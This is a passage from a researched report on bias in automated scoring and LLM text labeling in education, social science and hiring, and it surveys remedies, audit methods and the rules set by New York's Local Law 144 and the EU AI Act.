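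A model can also match the human total while mislabeling many individual items. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small open models label tweets. One of them, Zephyr, labeled 43.0% of a sample as hate speech, the same percentage as the human labels. But it missed 32% of the hateful tweets and wrongly labeled 24% of the others as hateful, and these errors canceled out. In a community where only 10% of tweets were hateful, the same error rates would produce an estimate of 28%.

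### The Rohingya interviews

Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, found this problem in real interviews. They used 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and local residents in Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists coded 789 of the interviews. ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, and two versions of Meta's Llama 2 coded the answers for 19 themes, with detailed instructions and four examples for each.

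ChatGPT agreed with the sociologists on 90.9% of decisions. But accuracy can be high simply because themes are rare. If a theme appears in 5% of answers, a model that never finds it is 95% accurate. Ashwin and colleagues therefore tested whether the errors varied with characteristics of the speakers, such as refugee status, education and income, and found that they did for many themes.

This changed the findings. In the sociologists' codes, refugees expressed low educational ambitions for their children significantly more often than hosts did. In ChatGPT's codes, this difference was reversed and not significant. Low ambitions were also significantly more common for sons in ChatGPT's codes, but not in the sociologists' codes.

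Secular hopes were about 1.2 times as common as religious ones in the sociologists' codes, but about three times as common in ChatGPT's. A study based on ChatGPT's codes would also have understated how much religion mattered to these mostly Muslim families.

Small models that Ashwin and colleagues trained on the sociologists' codes reached 96.9% accuracy, and their errors varied with speakers' characteristics for only one theme. The researchers had helped develop this method, and GPT-3.5 is now far out of date. Translation may also have contributed. The words of refugees who spoke Rohingya were transcribed into Bengali and then machine-translated into English, an extra step that Bengali speakers' words didn't need.

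Newer models still label people from some groups differently. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 LLMs, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Changing only the name in a short biography had small effects, and 116 of 2,964 comparisons were significant after correction. On average, the models labeled people with Black names as self-disciplined 6 percentage points less often than people with white names. They labeled people with Arab names as warm 2.4 percentage points less often, but these names signal ethnicity as well as religion.

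Dialect mattered more. When Törnberg wrote the same messages in African American English instead of standard English, the models coded them as angry 15 points more often and as toxic 9 points more often. A study that used these models to measure anger online could therefore exaggerate how angry Black users are. The gap for "professional" tone was 77 points, but it is harder to interpret because professional tone is partly a matter of style.

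LLM classification can also be less biased than the method it replaces. Political scientists often have to infer voters' race from their names and neighborhoods, and the errors distort estimates of racial gaps. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), estimates based on LLM classifications came closest to the true racial gaps in turnout and in living in a higher-income neighborhood. A specialized statistical method was more accurate for the gap in party registration.

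### Studies of the people who label the text

Other research appears to contradict these findings. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from three LLMs with those of individual people who had rated comments and emails for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness. How often the models agreed with a rater depended far more on how much people disagreed about the text than on the rater's gender, race or education, which made little difference.

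Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, ran a similar check on three other datasets with the open model gpt-oss-120b. In one, Muslim immigrants in the UK and a control group had labeled whether the same tweets about Brexit were hate speech. After correction, the model's error rate did not differ significantly between groups of raters in any dataset.

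These studies examine which raters an LLM agrees with, while Ashwin and colleagues and Törnberg examine whose words it codes wrongly. Because each rater judges texts by many writers, an LLM could agree equally often with Black and white raters and still code Black writers' messages as angrier than they are.

Similar error rates can also hide a difference between raters. In the Brexit data, one group labeled 5% of the tweets as hate speech and the other 21%. Unless the prompt describes the rater, the LLM has no basis for labeling the same tweet differently for each group, so its total must overstate the lower figure, understate the higher one, or do both.

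Age made a clearer difference in Mehrotra and colleagues' main experiment. When the prompt included a few examples, GPT-5.2's estimates of how polite people found emails were off by an average of 7.5 percentage points across age groups, but by 16.3 points for people aged 50 and over.

### Correcting the codes with a human sample

Researchers can correct an LLM's errors without hand-coding everything. They draw a random sample of passages, have people code it, and measure how far the LLM's codes are off:

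corrected share = LLM's share in all passages + average of (human code − LLM code) in the sample

In the invented example, suppose people code 200 random passages from each group. On average, they would find that the LLM's share is 5 points too high for hosts and 5 points too low for refugees, so both corrected shares are 20% and the false gap disappears. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected gap is about ±5 points, compared with ±8 points from the 400 human codes alone. The LLM still adds useful information, but much less than a reader would infer from its original interval of ±1.1 points.

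This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference. A related method, design-based supervised learning, also works when researchers use the coded theme to predict something else, such as a child's later grades. Fang and colleagues list free software for both.

The correction requires a random sample in which each passage's chance of selection is known, because the LLM may make different errors on passages that a researcher picks for being easy or interesting. It cannot remove a prejudice that the human coders share. Fang and colleagues recommend keeping the final test sample separate from the passages used to improve the prompt, since a prompt chosen for its results on one sample will look better on that sample than on others. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) points out that different LLMs make different systematic errors, so a researcher who changes models must recalculate the correction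 but can reuse the human codes.

A random sample may contain very few people from a small group, so Mehrotra and colleagues' method predicts where the LLM's errors are largest and collects more human labels there. In the politeness task, it collected an average of 12.2 labels from people aged 50 and over, up from 9.2, and cut the error for that group from 13.6 to 11.2 points. The average error across all age groups rose slightly, from 6.4 to 7.1 points, because it collected fewer labels from the other groups.

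### Simulated respondents

Some researchers have an LLM answer questionnaires in place of human respondents. The prompt describes a person, such as a woman in her thirties living in the United States, and the LLM answers as that person. Repeating this with many descriptions produces a "silicon sample". The method is cheap and especially tempting for studying groups that are hard to recruit.

One danger is flattening, in which simulated members of a group resemble one another more than real members do. Suppose 60 of 100 women in a group support a policy and 40 oppose it. An LLM that gives the most likely answer for each woman produces 100 supporters and no opponents.

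A simulated survey can match the real totals for every question and still misrepresent how individual people answer. For example, if a survey has two yes/no questions, half of the real respondents might answer yes to both and half no to both. A simulation in which half the people answer yes then no, and the other half no then yes, would get both totals right, but none of its simulated people would give the same pair of answers as a real respondent.

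Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, devised a test of how well simulated survey respondents cover real ones. They used 100 questions from each of two surveys of US residents, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. For each real respondent, they found the simulated respondent with the most similar set of answers and measured the distance between the two. They took the distance within which 95% of real respondents had a match, then divided it by the same figure for matches among real people. A result of 1 means that the simulation covers real people as well as another human sample would, and higher values mean worse coverage.

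| Source of the comparison respondents | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model that keeps correlations between pairs of answers | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn independently from the human answers | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six LLMs | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |

Under the main settings, all six LLMs, including GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, did worse than independent sampling. That method ignores any connection between a person's answers, so it can easily produce someone who strongly supports a party but opposes all its policies. However, it uses the real answers of the group it imitates, an advantage the LLMs lacked.

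Three of the LLMs produced people close to typical and left out unusual ones, which is a form of flattening. In the election survey, the other three produced people unlike any real respondent.

When the prompt included all of a respondent's earlier answers instead of at most three, two models did significantly better than independent sampling on one survey each. The larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did very slightly better than independent sampling on the election survey. But no LLM matched the statistical model that keeps correlations.

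This test measures coverage, and a poor result is not evidence of bias against any particular group. Kumagae and Kaneko simulated people with specific combinations of attributes, including income in one survey, but averaged the results across them. The average does not show whether the people who were not covered were more often poor, Black or Muslim.

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) measured how much of the variation in answers a group characteristic explains. They tested four LLMs on US social attitudes and on values in 63 countries. Among real Americans, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks, but in one simulation they explained about 67%. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures were about 10% for real people and 60 to 69% for the models. Larger models exaggerated these effects at least as much as the smallest one.

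Chen and colleagues present this as the opposite of flattening, meaning the loss of differences between groups. But a loss of variation within groups would contribute to it. If variation between groups is 1 and variation within them is 9, group membership explains 10% of the total. If variation within groups falls to 1, group membership explains 50%, even though the groups' averages have not changed. In these simulations the averages also moved apart, with gaps between groups two to four times as large as in reality. A researcher could therefore report a deep division between two groups that mostly agree.

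Chen and colleagues' prompts for the US survey included race but not religion or income, so their results cannot show how the models would portray Muslims or poor families. To find out, a researcher would compare both the average and the spread of simulated and real answers separately for each group. General surveys of Americans may contain too few Muslims for this comparison.

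## What reduces the bias, and by how much

A random sample of human codes can correct an LLM's total for a whole group of interviews, but it cannot show which student's mark is wrong. To treat individual students more fairly, the developer has to change the training data or training method, or the institution has to change how it uses the scores.

### Better labels and samples

Reducing bias starts with the labels, because most later remedies treat them as true and so preserve any bias in them. Blind marking by several people can prevent some of that bias, and clear criteria may help too.

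If the labels are sound, more examples from a rare group can help. In *BRIDGE the Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied eighth graders' short answers to five questions on the California Science Test. People had marked each answer 0, 1 or 2. English learners wrote about 14% of the answers and seldom got a 2. The researchers trained a BERT-based scorer on about 1,400 answers per question. It widened the gap in the share of 2s between English learners and other students by an average of 1.2 percentage points compared with the human marks.

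They then added 20 top-scoring answers by English learners to the training data for each question, using four different sources.

| Answers added | Widening of the gap in top marks, average of five questions |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2 points |
| Copies of answers already in the data | 1.2 points |
| GPT-4o's paraphrases of those answers | 1.3 points |
| Real answers that the researchers had held back | 0.9 points |
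| Synthetic answers | 0.7 points |

To make the synthetic answers, GPT-4o rewrote the science from another student's top-scoring answer in the style of an English learner. A second model discarded any that did not look like a student's work. Accuracy stayed at about 91% throughout. Copies probably failed because they gave the scorer no new wording to learn from.

The improvement is small, and results varied so much between training runs that synthetic answers may have outperformed real ones by chance. Neither kind helped on one of the five questions. The method also assumes that style and content are separate, which is reasonable for a science answer but not for a language exam.

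*Who Gets the Benefit of the Doubt?* reports that changing the racial composition of the training data traded false positives against false negatives between groups of students. A developer who adds data therefore needs to check both error rates afterward.

### Reweighting

Reweighting keeps the same students but makes some count more than others in training. The usual rule, which Kamiran and Calders published in 2012, gives each student the weight

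*w* = P(outcome) / P(outcome given group)

Suppose 700 of 1,000 past students graduated, including 600 of the 800 in group A and 100 of the 200 in group B.

| | Students | Weight | Students × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, graduated | 600 | 0.70/0.75 = 0.93 | 560 |
| Group A, left | 200 | 0.30/0.25 = 1.20 | 240 |
| Group B, graduated | 100 | 0.70/0.50 = 1.40 | 140 |
| Group B, left | 100 | 0.30/0.50 = 0.60 | 60 |

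After weighting, the graduation rate is 70% in each group, so group membership alone no longer predicts the outcome. This pushes a model toward demographic parity but does not directly equalize error rates. Group B's total weight is still 200, so this rule does not compensate for a group's small size.

Other schemes balance the data by, for example, dropping some students from the larger group. *Debiasing Education Algorithms* (Idowu, 2023, International Journal of Artificial Intelligence in Education) reviewed 12 studies. In one, eight of 11 balancing methods improved fairness by gender on at least two of three tasks. In another, which predicted grades, weighting the data to balance race lowered accuracy for every racial group except Pacific Islanders.

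### Fairness terms and adversarial training

Ordinary training minimizes prediction error. A developer can add a penalty for unfairness:

total loss = prediction error + λ × gap between groups

The developer chooses λ, the weight on the gap. Suppose one model has an error of 0.20 and a gap of 0.10, and another has an error of 0.22 and a gap of 0.02. With λ = 0, training selects the first because only error counts. With λ = 0.5, error plus λ times the gap is 0.25 for the first model and 0.23 for the second, so training selects the second.

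Adversarial training uses two models. One predicts the mark or outcome, and the other predicts the student's group from the first model's internal representation of the student. Training adjusts the first model to predict the outcome well while making the group harder for the second to predict. In the grade-prediction study in Idowu's review, this gave the most equal results across racial groups with little loss of accuracy.

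The method involved a larger trade-off in an essay-scoring test. In *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning*, Fan and Yun (2026) combined two collections totaling about 30,000 essays and put the marks on a scale from 0 to 1. Among essays with human marks above 0.8, they measured how much lower the automated scorer marked second-language writers than native speakers.

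| Scorer | Gap | Agreement with human marks (QWK) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, no remedy | 0.203 | 0.701 |
| DeBERTa, no remedy | 0.103 | 0.728 |
| DeBERTa, more weight on second-language writers | 0.094 | 0.732 |
| DeBERTa, adversarial training | 0.071 | 0.701 |
| DeBERTa, matched essays | 0.062 | 0.756 |

In the last method, Fan and Yun paired essays by native and second-language writers that had almost the same human mark. Training moved the model's representations of the two essays closer together and moved them away from that of a third essay with a clearly different mark. This cut the gap by about 40% and improved agreement, perhaps because the scorer had been treating long, complex sentences as errors. It also lowered everyone's marks slightly.

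Fan and Yun's study is small, and both authors are at a high school. Many of the second-language essays came from a separate collection with its own marks, so two essays marked 0.85 may not be equally good. The choice of base model also mattered more than any remedy, since DeBERTa's gap was half of RoBERTa's before Fan and Yun applied one.

### Separate thresholds for each group

An institution can also keep the model unchanged and set a different threshold for each group. The four-score dropout model described earlier flags everyone who scores above 0.5. The last column shows the effect of raising the threshold to 0.8 for group B only.

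| | Group A at 0.5 | Group B at 0.5 | Group B at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 3.75% | 10% | 3.3% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 55% |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 80% | 90% |

The false positive rates are now almost equal. The change spares 40 students in group B a needless flag, but the university misses 60 more students who will leave. This does more harm than good if a flag brings tutoring, but it may be worthwhile if a flag delays entry. The university also has to know each student's group when it makes the decision, because a student with a score of 0.6 now gets a flag in group A but not in group B.

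Idowu describes a study in which Lee and Kizilcec set separate thresholds by race and gender to equalize true positive rates. The predictions remained unfair by demographic parity and predictive parity, as expected from the impossibility result.

More complicated adjustments after training can do worse than no adjustment. Opoku, Pei and Xing (2025), in *Unveiling Accuracy-Fairness Trade-Offs*, tested four remedies on data from 25,690 students at the Open University in the UK. One changed the finished model's scores to bring error rates closer together. It lowered accuracy, left large gaps by age and neighborhood deprivation, and had the largest gap by disability. The other three changed the data before training and generally did better.

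Opoku and colleagues wanted models to find struggling students equally well in every group. But they counted passing as the positive result, so their main measure compares how well the models recognize students who pass. A university that wants to find struggling students would have to compare the share of failing students in each group whom the models wrongly predict will pass.

### A national test of four remedies

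*Inside the Black Box* (Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough comparison of ways to reduce bias in predictions of college success. It uses data from a national survey that followed US students who were in tenth grade in 2002. The dataset has 15,244 students and 27 inputs, including grades, family background and facts about the high school. The researchers predicted whether students who had attended a four-year college would have a bachelor's degree eight years after they were due to finish high school.

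The researchers used four common kinds of model: a decision tree, a random forest (which combines many trees), logistic regression and a support vector machine. They trained each model on data from 80% of the students and used it to predict the outcomes of the rest, repeating this with 30 random splits. The predictions were correct about 77% of the time on average, with no significant differences between the models.

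The study counts success as the positive result, so its false negatives are graduates the model predicted would fail. These same people would be false positives if the model flagged students as "at risk". The four measures compare groups by the share predicted to succeed, the false negative rate, the false positive rate, and the two kinds of error combined. The table gives the random forest's results before any remedy.

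| | White | Asian and Pacific Islander | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earned a degree | 72% | 73% | 56% | 63% |
| Predicted to earn one | 84% | 89% | 60% | 61% |
| Graduates predicted to fail | 12% | 6% | 19% | 21% |
| Non-graduates predicted to succeed | 65% | 73% | 33% | 28% |

These figures imply that the random forest was right about 73% of white students, 75% of Black students and 76% of Hispanic students, although Gándara and colleagues describe the models as less accurate for Black and Hispanic students. The kind of error differs by group. If a college used the predictions for admission, it would turn away more Black and Hispanic applicants who would have graduated. If it used them to offer tutoring, it would overlook about two thirds of the white students who needed help.

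The researchers then tried four remedies, and reported the random forest's results in most detail.

- Reweighting made little difference.
- The "disparate impact remover" changes the other inputs until their values are spread similarly in each group. It reduced the gaps, especially for Black students.
- "Exponentiated gradient reduction" retrains the model repeatedly with new weights to meet a fairness limit. It worked best, and narrowed the gaps for Black and Hispanic students on all four measures.
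- A "meta-fair classifier", which also builds fairness limits into training, reduced the gaps in errors but not the gap in predicted success. Its results varied more from split to split.

The remedies generally lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points, but the meta-fair classifier raised it by 10 to 17 points. A fairness constraint narrows the choice of models, so it would not normally improve predictions that much. A college should find out what caused the gain before relying on it.

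None of the remedies removed the disparities on any measure. One reason is that the software accepts only two groups, so the researchers combined white and Asian students into one group and everyone else into another. Bringing those two averages together can still leave Black and Hispanic students with different gaps. The disparate impact remover is also designed to equalize rates of predicted success, so it has no direct effect on errors. Results for the smaller groups varied considerably between splits, so a correction learned from one set of students may not fit the next. Because graduation rates differ between groups, only a model with uninformative predictions, such as one that predicts success for everyone, could have closed the gaps on all four measures at once.

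### Whether fairness costs accuracy

Idowu concludes that most of the 12 studies found no strict trade-off between fairness and accuracy. This is an overstatement, because the review's text names only five that support it. One of the five only compared models with and without protected attributes, and found little change in accuracy or fairness. Three of the five measured fairness by ABROCA, which depends on how well a model ranks students within each group and can improve along with accuracy.

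This is compatible with the results of Gándara and colleagues, who asked whether remedies eliminate the gaps. Idowu asked whether narrowing a gap makes predictions worse, and on that point the two largely agree, since a loss of 1 or 2 points is small.

Developers have to trade accuracy for a smaller gap between groups only after they have made the easy improvements that help both. Suppose a college's model is 77% accurate with a 10-point gap between groups. Better attendance data might raise accuracy to 78% and cut the gap to 6 points. If no available model is both more accurate and has a smaller gap than this improved one, cutting the gap to 2 points might lower accuracy to 76%. Studies are therefore more likely to find a trade-off if they start from a good model rather than a poor one, or if they require a gap of zero.

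Biased labels can also make a fairer model look less accurate, as they did in the admissions study. Users may also object to a fairer system. Idowu describes a career recommender that became fairer and more accurate after its developers removed gender bias, but participants in a trial with over 200 college students preferred the biased version.

### Removing race or gender from the inputs

Deleting the protected attribute is the simplest remedy, but it usually changes little. Gándara and colleagues cite a study by Yu and others of dropout at a large US university, in which including protected attributes did not affect accuracy and made predictions only modestly fairer. They also cite Bird and others, who removed the attributes from models for Virginia's community colleges and saw performance change by less than 1%. Opoku and colleagues had a better result when they removed neighborhood deprivation,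 which narrowed an already small gap.

Proxies partly explain why deleting a protected attribute can change little. A student's address can indicate race, and Idowu mentions that a liking for certain brands can indicate gender. But deleting race would also change little if students with the same grades and attendance were equally likely to leave whatever their race, because race, recorded or inferred, would then not improve the model's predictions.

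Keeping the attribute is easiest to justify when the same record means different things in different groups. Suppose 40% of group A's students with ten absences leave, but only 20% of group B's do, where many students miss classes because of jobs. If the groups are the same size and the model doesn't use group membership, it gives all these students a risk of 30%, which is too low for A and too high for B. Adding group membership corrects both estimates. Recording the reason for each absence might do the same without judging anyone by their group.

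The argument against using the attribute is that it can carry past disadvantage into new predictions, as in the earlier example of a model that subtracts five points for belonging to a group. Students may also reasonably object to being scored lower because of their race, even if this makes predictions more accurate on average. This objection is stronger for admission decisions than for offers of tutoring.

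A compromise is to use the attribute in training but not in the final prediction, though how a developer does this matters. The grade-prediction study in Idowu's review included race as an ordinary input during training and left it out afterward. This version most often had the best accuracy, but it was the least fair. Reweighting and adversarial training also require each student's group during training, but they use it to weaken the link between group and prediction. Deleting the attribute from the records would rule out both methods.

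### Remedies for LLMs

Schools can seldom retrain a commercial LLM, so they mostly change what they send it. Removing a name prevents any bias that depends on the name. *EduFair-Bench* (2026), which tests LLM tutors, found that names alone changed how the tutors taught, with an average effect size of 0.14 in physics and about 0.07 in math and chemistry. Llama 3.1 8B's teaching hardly changed with explicit descriptions of a student but changed more with names that signaled both gender and ethnicity (0.205), so a school that removed only the descriptions would leave the bias from names in place.

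Removing names does not address bias caused by the writing itself. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* tested whether a prompt telling models not to penalize grammar, style or non-standard English can reduce that bias. The researchers wrote 20 short essays and rewrote each one with grammar errors, in informal language and in non-native phrasing, while trying to keep the content the same. The table shows how many points out of 10 each rewritten version lost.

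| | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Answers in math and programming lost little or nothing. The instruction did not prevent the penalty in essays. It may have reduced it, but the researchers did not run the same test without the instruction. The arguments in some informal versions may also have been less precise. Howell and colleagues cite other research in which fairness instructions often reduced bias only superficially.

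Scored examples greatly affect the level of marks. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) compared AI and human marks for physics essays.

| | Average mark | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Human markers | 66.3 | 6.1 |
| AI without the marking scheme | 52.4 | 11.0 |
| AI with the marking scheme | 53.6 | 9.8 |
| AI with the scheme and five marked essays | 64.0 | 4.3 |

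The examples closed most of the gap in averages but left the AI's marks closer together than the human ones (score compression). The human markers also agreed poorly with each other, so the AI could have learned what marks usually look like without learning to recognize a good essay. Examples do not guarantee equal treatment either. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o three scored essays, with one high, one medium and one low mark, and its errors still differed by the writer's first language.

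Fine-tuning on human marks doesn't automatically remove gaps between groups. Gemma's marks for TOEFL essays differed by first language after fine-tuning. Developers can also fine-tune against bias directly. To do this, *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations* (2025) assembled 5,390 examples, half of them built around prompts that tend to provoke biased answers. A model trained this way may learn to hide a preference or may overcorrect it. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found a few cases in which LLM reviewers favored authors from lower-ranked universities or underrepresented groups, and suggest fairness tuning as a possible cause.

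Recalibration changes the marks after the model has produced them. In the earlier example of score compression, the machine moved every mark a fifth of the way toward 70. A school that has enough human marks to discover this can reverse it:

corrected mark = 70 + (machine mark − 70) / 0.8

A 78 becomes 80 again and a 62 becomes 60. This removes the false gap between the groups, and the school needs no record of who belongs to which group, but any random errors in the machine's marks grow by a quarter.

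A separate correction for each group is riskier. Gayed points out that the consistent difference between first languages in Gemma's marks could be corrected this way, but only after someone establishes that it is bias. If the Korean speakers' essays were weaker, extra marks would be unfair to everyone else. Identical essays from students in different groups would also get different marks.

### Whether reviewers catch or copy the bias

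The clearest measurements of human review come from hiring. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) scored the gender balance of recruiters' shortlists, with higher scores meaning fairer ones. The AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699. Recruiters corrected much of the imbalance when they picked candidates from those recommendations, raising the score to 0.791, close to the 0.813 for recruiters who searched without them.

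*BiasLab* (2026) describes an experiment with the opposite result. People who saw recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favored up to 90% of the time, while people without AI chose candidates from each group at equal rates. The recruiters in the first study could skip the recommendations and search for themselves, which may have made them more independent. The studies also examined different kinds of bias, so they don't show which result to expect from a teacher who checks an AI's marks.

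A school could measure how often teachers correct the machine's errors for each group of students by lowering its marks by two points on a random sample of essays and showing teachers the altered marks. Teachers who write down their own mark before seeing the machine's can't simply copy it, but this loses most of the time the machine was meant to save.

### Remedies that fail on a new model or task

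Many of these results hold only for the system that produced them. Gándara and colleagues found that reweighting worked better with logistic regression and support vector machines, while the disparate impact remover worked better with tree-based models. Thresholds and recalibration formulas depend on the distribution of one model's scores, so a school has to recalculate them after every model update and check them on each new group of students.

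Prompts are just as fragile. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), a study of two computer science exams, reports that an LLM collapsed and marked genuine attempts far too low. Testing a single prompt would not have revealed the problem, so the study advises against adopting an LLM grader based on one accurate prompt. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments is specific to model, prompt and institution* (2026) reports that agreement also depends on the institution.

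A school that has sound human marks can use them again to train or test its next model. Removing names also works with any model, as long as the essay itself does not identify the student.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause of bias | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Markers gave one group unfair marks | Blind marking by several people, with clear criteria | Fairly good for hiding identity; the experiment on clear criteria has other possible explanations |
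| Few examples from one group | More real or synthetic examples | One careful study of five science questions, with small gains |
| Records omit something important about one group | Collect the missing information | Sound in principle, with few before-and-after tests |
| Group and outcome are linked in past records | Reweighting or fairness terms in training | Good evidence that fairness terms narrow gaps without closing them; weak for reweighting |
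| The scorer treats second-language style as poor work | Matched essays or adversarial training | One small study, with cuts of 31% to 40% |
| Groups have different base rates | Choose which error matters most, then set thresholds | The effect on each error rate is certain; whether it is worth the cost is a value judgment |
| Scores avoid the ends of the scale | Recalibrate all marks against human ones | Strong in theory; needs reliable human marks |
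| A name or label in the prompt | Remove it | Strong for that cue, none for clues in the writing |
| An LLM penalizes informal or non-native writing | Human marking of essays; an instruction is not enough | Good evidence that the penalty survives an instruction in two models |
| Mistakes about individual students | Review by someone who judges the work first | Mixed, and mostly from hiring |

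## Who audits, and what the law requires

Choosing a remedy requires knowing what causes a gap. The evidence is often in records that only the developer or the school can open, so what an audit can find depends on who carries it out.

| Auditor | Access | What they can easily miss | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, its training data and test results before release | How schools use the scores | The developer |
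| School, university or journal | Its own records, later outcomes and what staff did | Problems in groups too small to test, and the workings of a commercial model | The institution |
| Hired auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Anything the client keeps out of the contract | The client |
| Regulator | Documents and records it has the power to demand | Systems that nobody declares or complains about | Taxpayers |
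| Outside researchers and journalists | Outputs, public records and interviews | Real outcomes, and causes inside the model | Universities, grant funders and newsrooms |

Developers can fix a model before anyone uses it, but they also choose how to test it. Respondus staff, for example, decided which flags in the company's own videos counted as errors. Schools can link a flag to what happened to the student afterward, but they might not publish their findings. Wisconsin did not publish its 2021 analysis of its dropout scores.

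A hired auditor brings expertise but may want more work from the client. The client may also keep the report private, like the study of Proctorio's software that the university cited in the Pocornie case. A school can reduce both problems by agreeing in the contract, before anyone knows the results, that the auditor will choose the measures and publish the report. The Louisville researchers were unusually well placed because they studied real exams at their own university and did not work for the software company.

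### Auditing a system through its outputs

Anyone who can submit text to a system and read its scores can measure its errors without seeing the model. The auditor needs a pool of texts with known correct answers and known groups. Companies often charge for each query and limit their number, so Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, developed a way to choose the most informative texts:

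1. The auditor submits a small sample that includes both groups.
2. The auditor trains two small language models to reproduce the scores received so far. Training pushes one toward the largest possible gap between the groups and the other toward the smallest.
3. The auditor finds the texts on which the two models disagree most and submits those to the real system.
4. The auditor repeats steps 2 and 3 until the two estimates of the gap are close together.

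Suppose the two models both fit the scores from the first 50 queries, but one estimates the gap at 0.02 and the other at 0.20. The auditor's estimate is then 0.11, give or take 0.09. If both models predict a score of 0.7 for a text, its real score will probably not show which model is wrong. If one predicts 0.9 and the other 0.3, the real score will rule out at least one of them.

Hartmann and colleagues measured the gap between groups in the area under the ROC curve (AUC). They counted the queries needed to bring the average error of the estimate below a limit, and compared their method with random sampling that balanced the groups.

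| System | Real gap in AUC | Limit on error | Queries, chosen texts | Queries, random texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech detector, made biased on purpose | About 0.14 | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| | | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, inferring occupations from biographies | 0.02 to 0.045 | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| | | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

GPT-4.1-mini is closer to what an outside auditor of a school's software would face, and the savings there were smaller. Its real gap was also hardly larger than the stricter error limit of 0.02. With an error that large, an auditor could report a real gap of 0.02 as zero or as 0.04. The estimated ranges were also less reliable for this model, and Hartmann and colleagues advise against treating them as a guarantee.

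The method saves queries, but the auditor still needs the correct answer and the group for every text in the pool, which held about 50,000 texts in each test. Auditing an essay scorer this way would take thousands of essays with reliable human marks and records of who wrote them, which are much harder to get than queries. A school with 500 such essays might as well submit them all. Like ABROCA, the AUC gap would not detect a system that took two marks off every essay by one group. Hartmann and colleagues expect the method to work with other measures, such as gaps in error rates.

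### What happened when New York required audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of hiring software since 2023. An employer may not use such a tool unless the tool was audited within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notice, according to the *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

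The audits cover only race and gender, and the main measure is an impact ratio. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 30/40 = 0.75. This ratio measures demographic parity, so it does not measure errors. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has met the audit requirement, although it may still be breaking other discrimination laws.

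*Null Compliance* (2024) found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates among 391 employers. Employers that published neither did not necessarily break the law, which applies only to tools that play a large part in the decision. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools meet that test, so outsiders can't tell which employers are exempt and which are ignoring the law.

The New York State Comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In a review of 32 companies, the city had found one case of possible non-compliance and the Comptroller's staff found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose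 their use of AI, and applicants often did not know it was being used, according to the Comptroller's press release, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has agreed to most of the recommended changes.

A similar law for schools would probably fail the same way if it relied on complaints, because a student can't complain about a model she has never heard of. The law would be easier to enforce if every school had to publish a list of its AI systems, even an empty one, because a missing list would be a violation anyone could spot.

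### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies four kinds of AI use in education as high-risk, according to the European Commission's *Recital 56* page: deciding admission or assigning people to institutions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a person should receive, and monitoring students for prohibited behavior during tests.

Admissions models, essay scorers and exam monitoring software clearly fit these categories. A dropout model that only prompts a tutor to call the student may not fit any of them. A teacher who runs homework through a detector of AI-written text isn't monitoring a test, but the detector may count as evaluating learning outcomes if it affects the mark. The Commission published draft guidelines on such questions in May 2026. The law firm Freshfields points out that, under the draft, involving a person in the decision does not exempt a system.

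The Act gives most of the duties to the developer of a high-risk system. The system's training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people it will assess. The developer must look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination or harm fundamental rights, take steps to prevent and correct them, and test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance. Schools must arrange human oversight and monitor the system in use, and public institutions must assess its effects on fundamental rights before they first use it.

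The EU AI Act doesn't specify a fairness measure or a maximum gap between groups. Developers assess their own educational systems. Among the uses on the Act's high-risk list, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026.

None of these high-risk duties apply yet. The amendment postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

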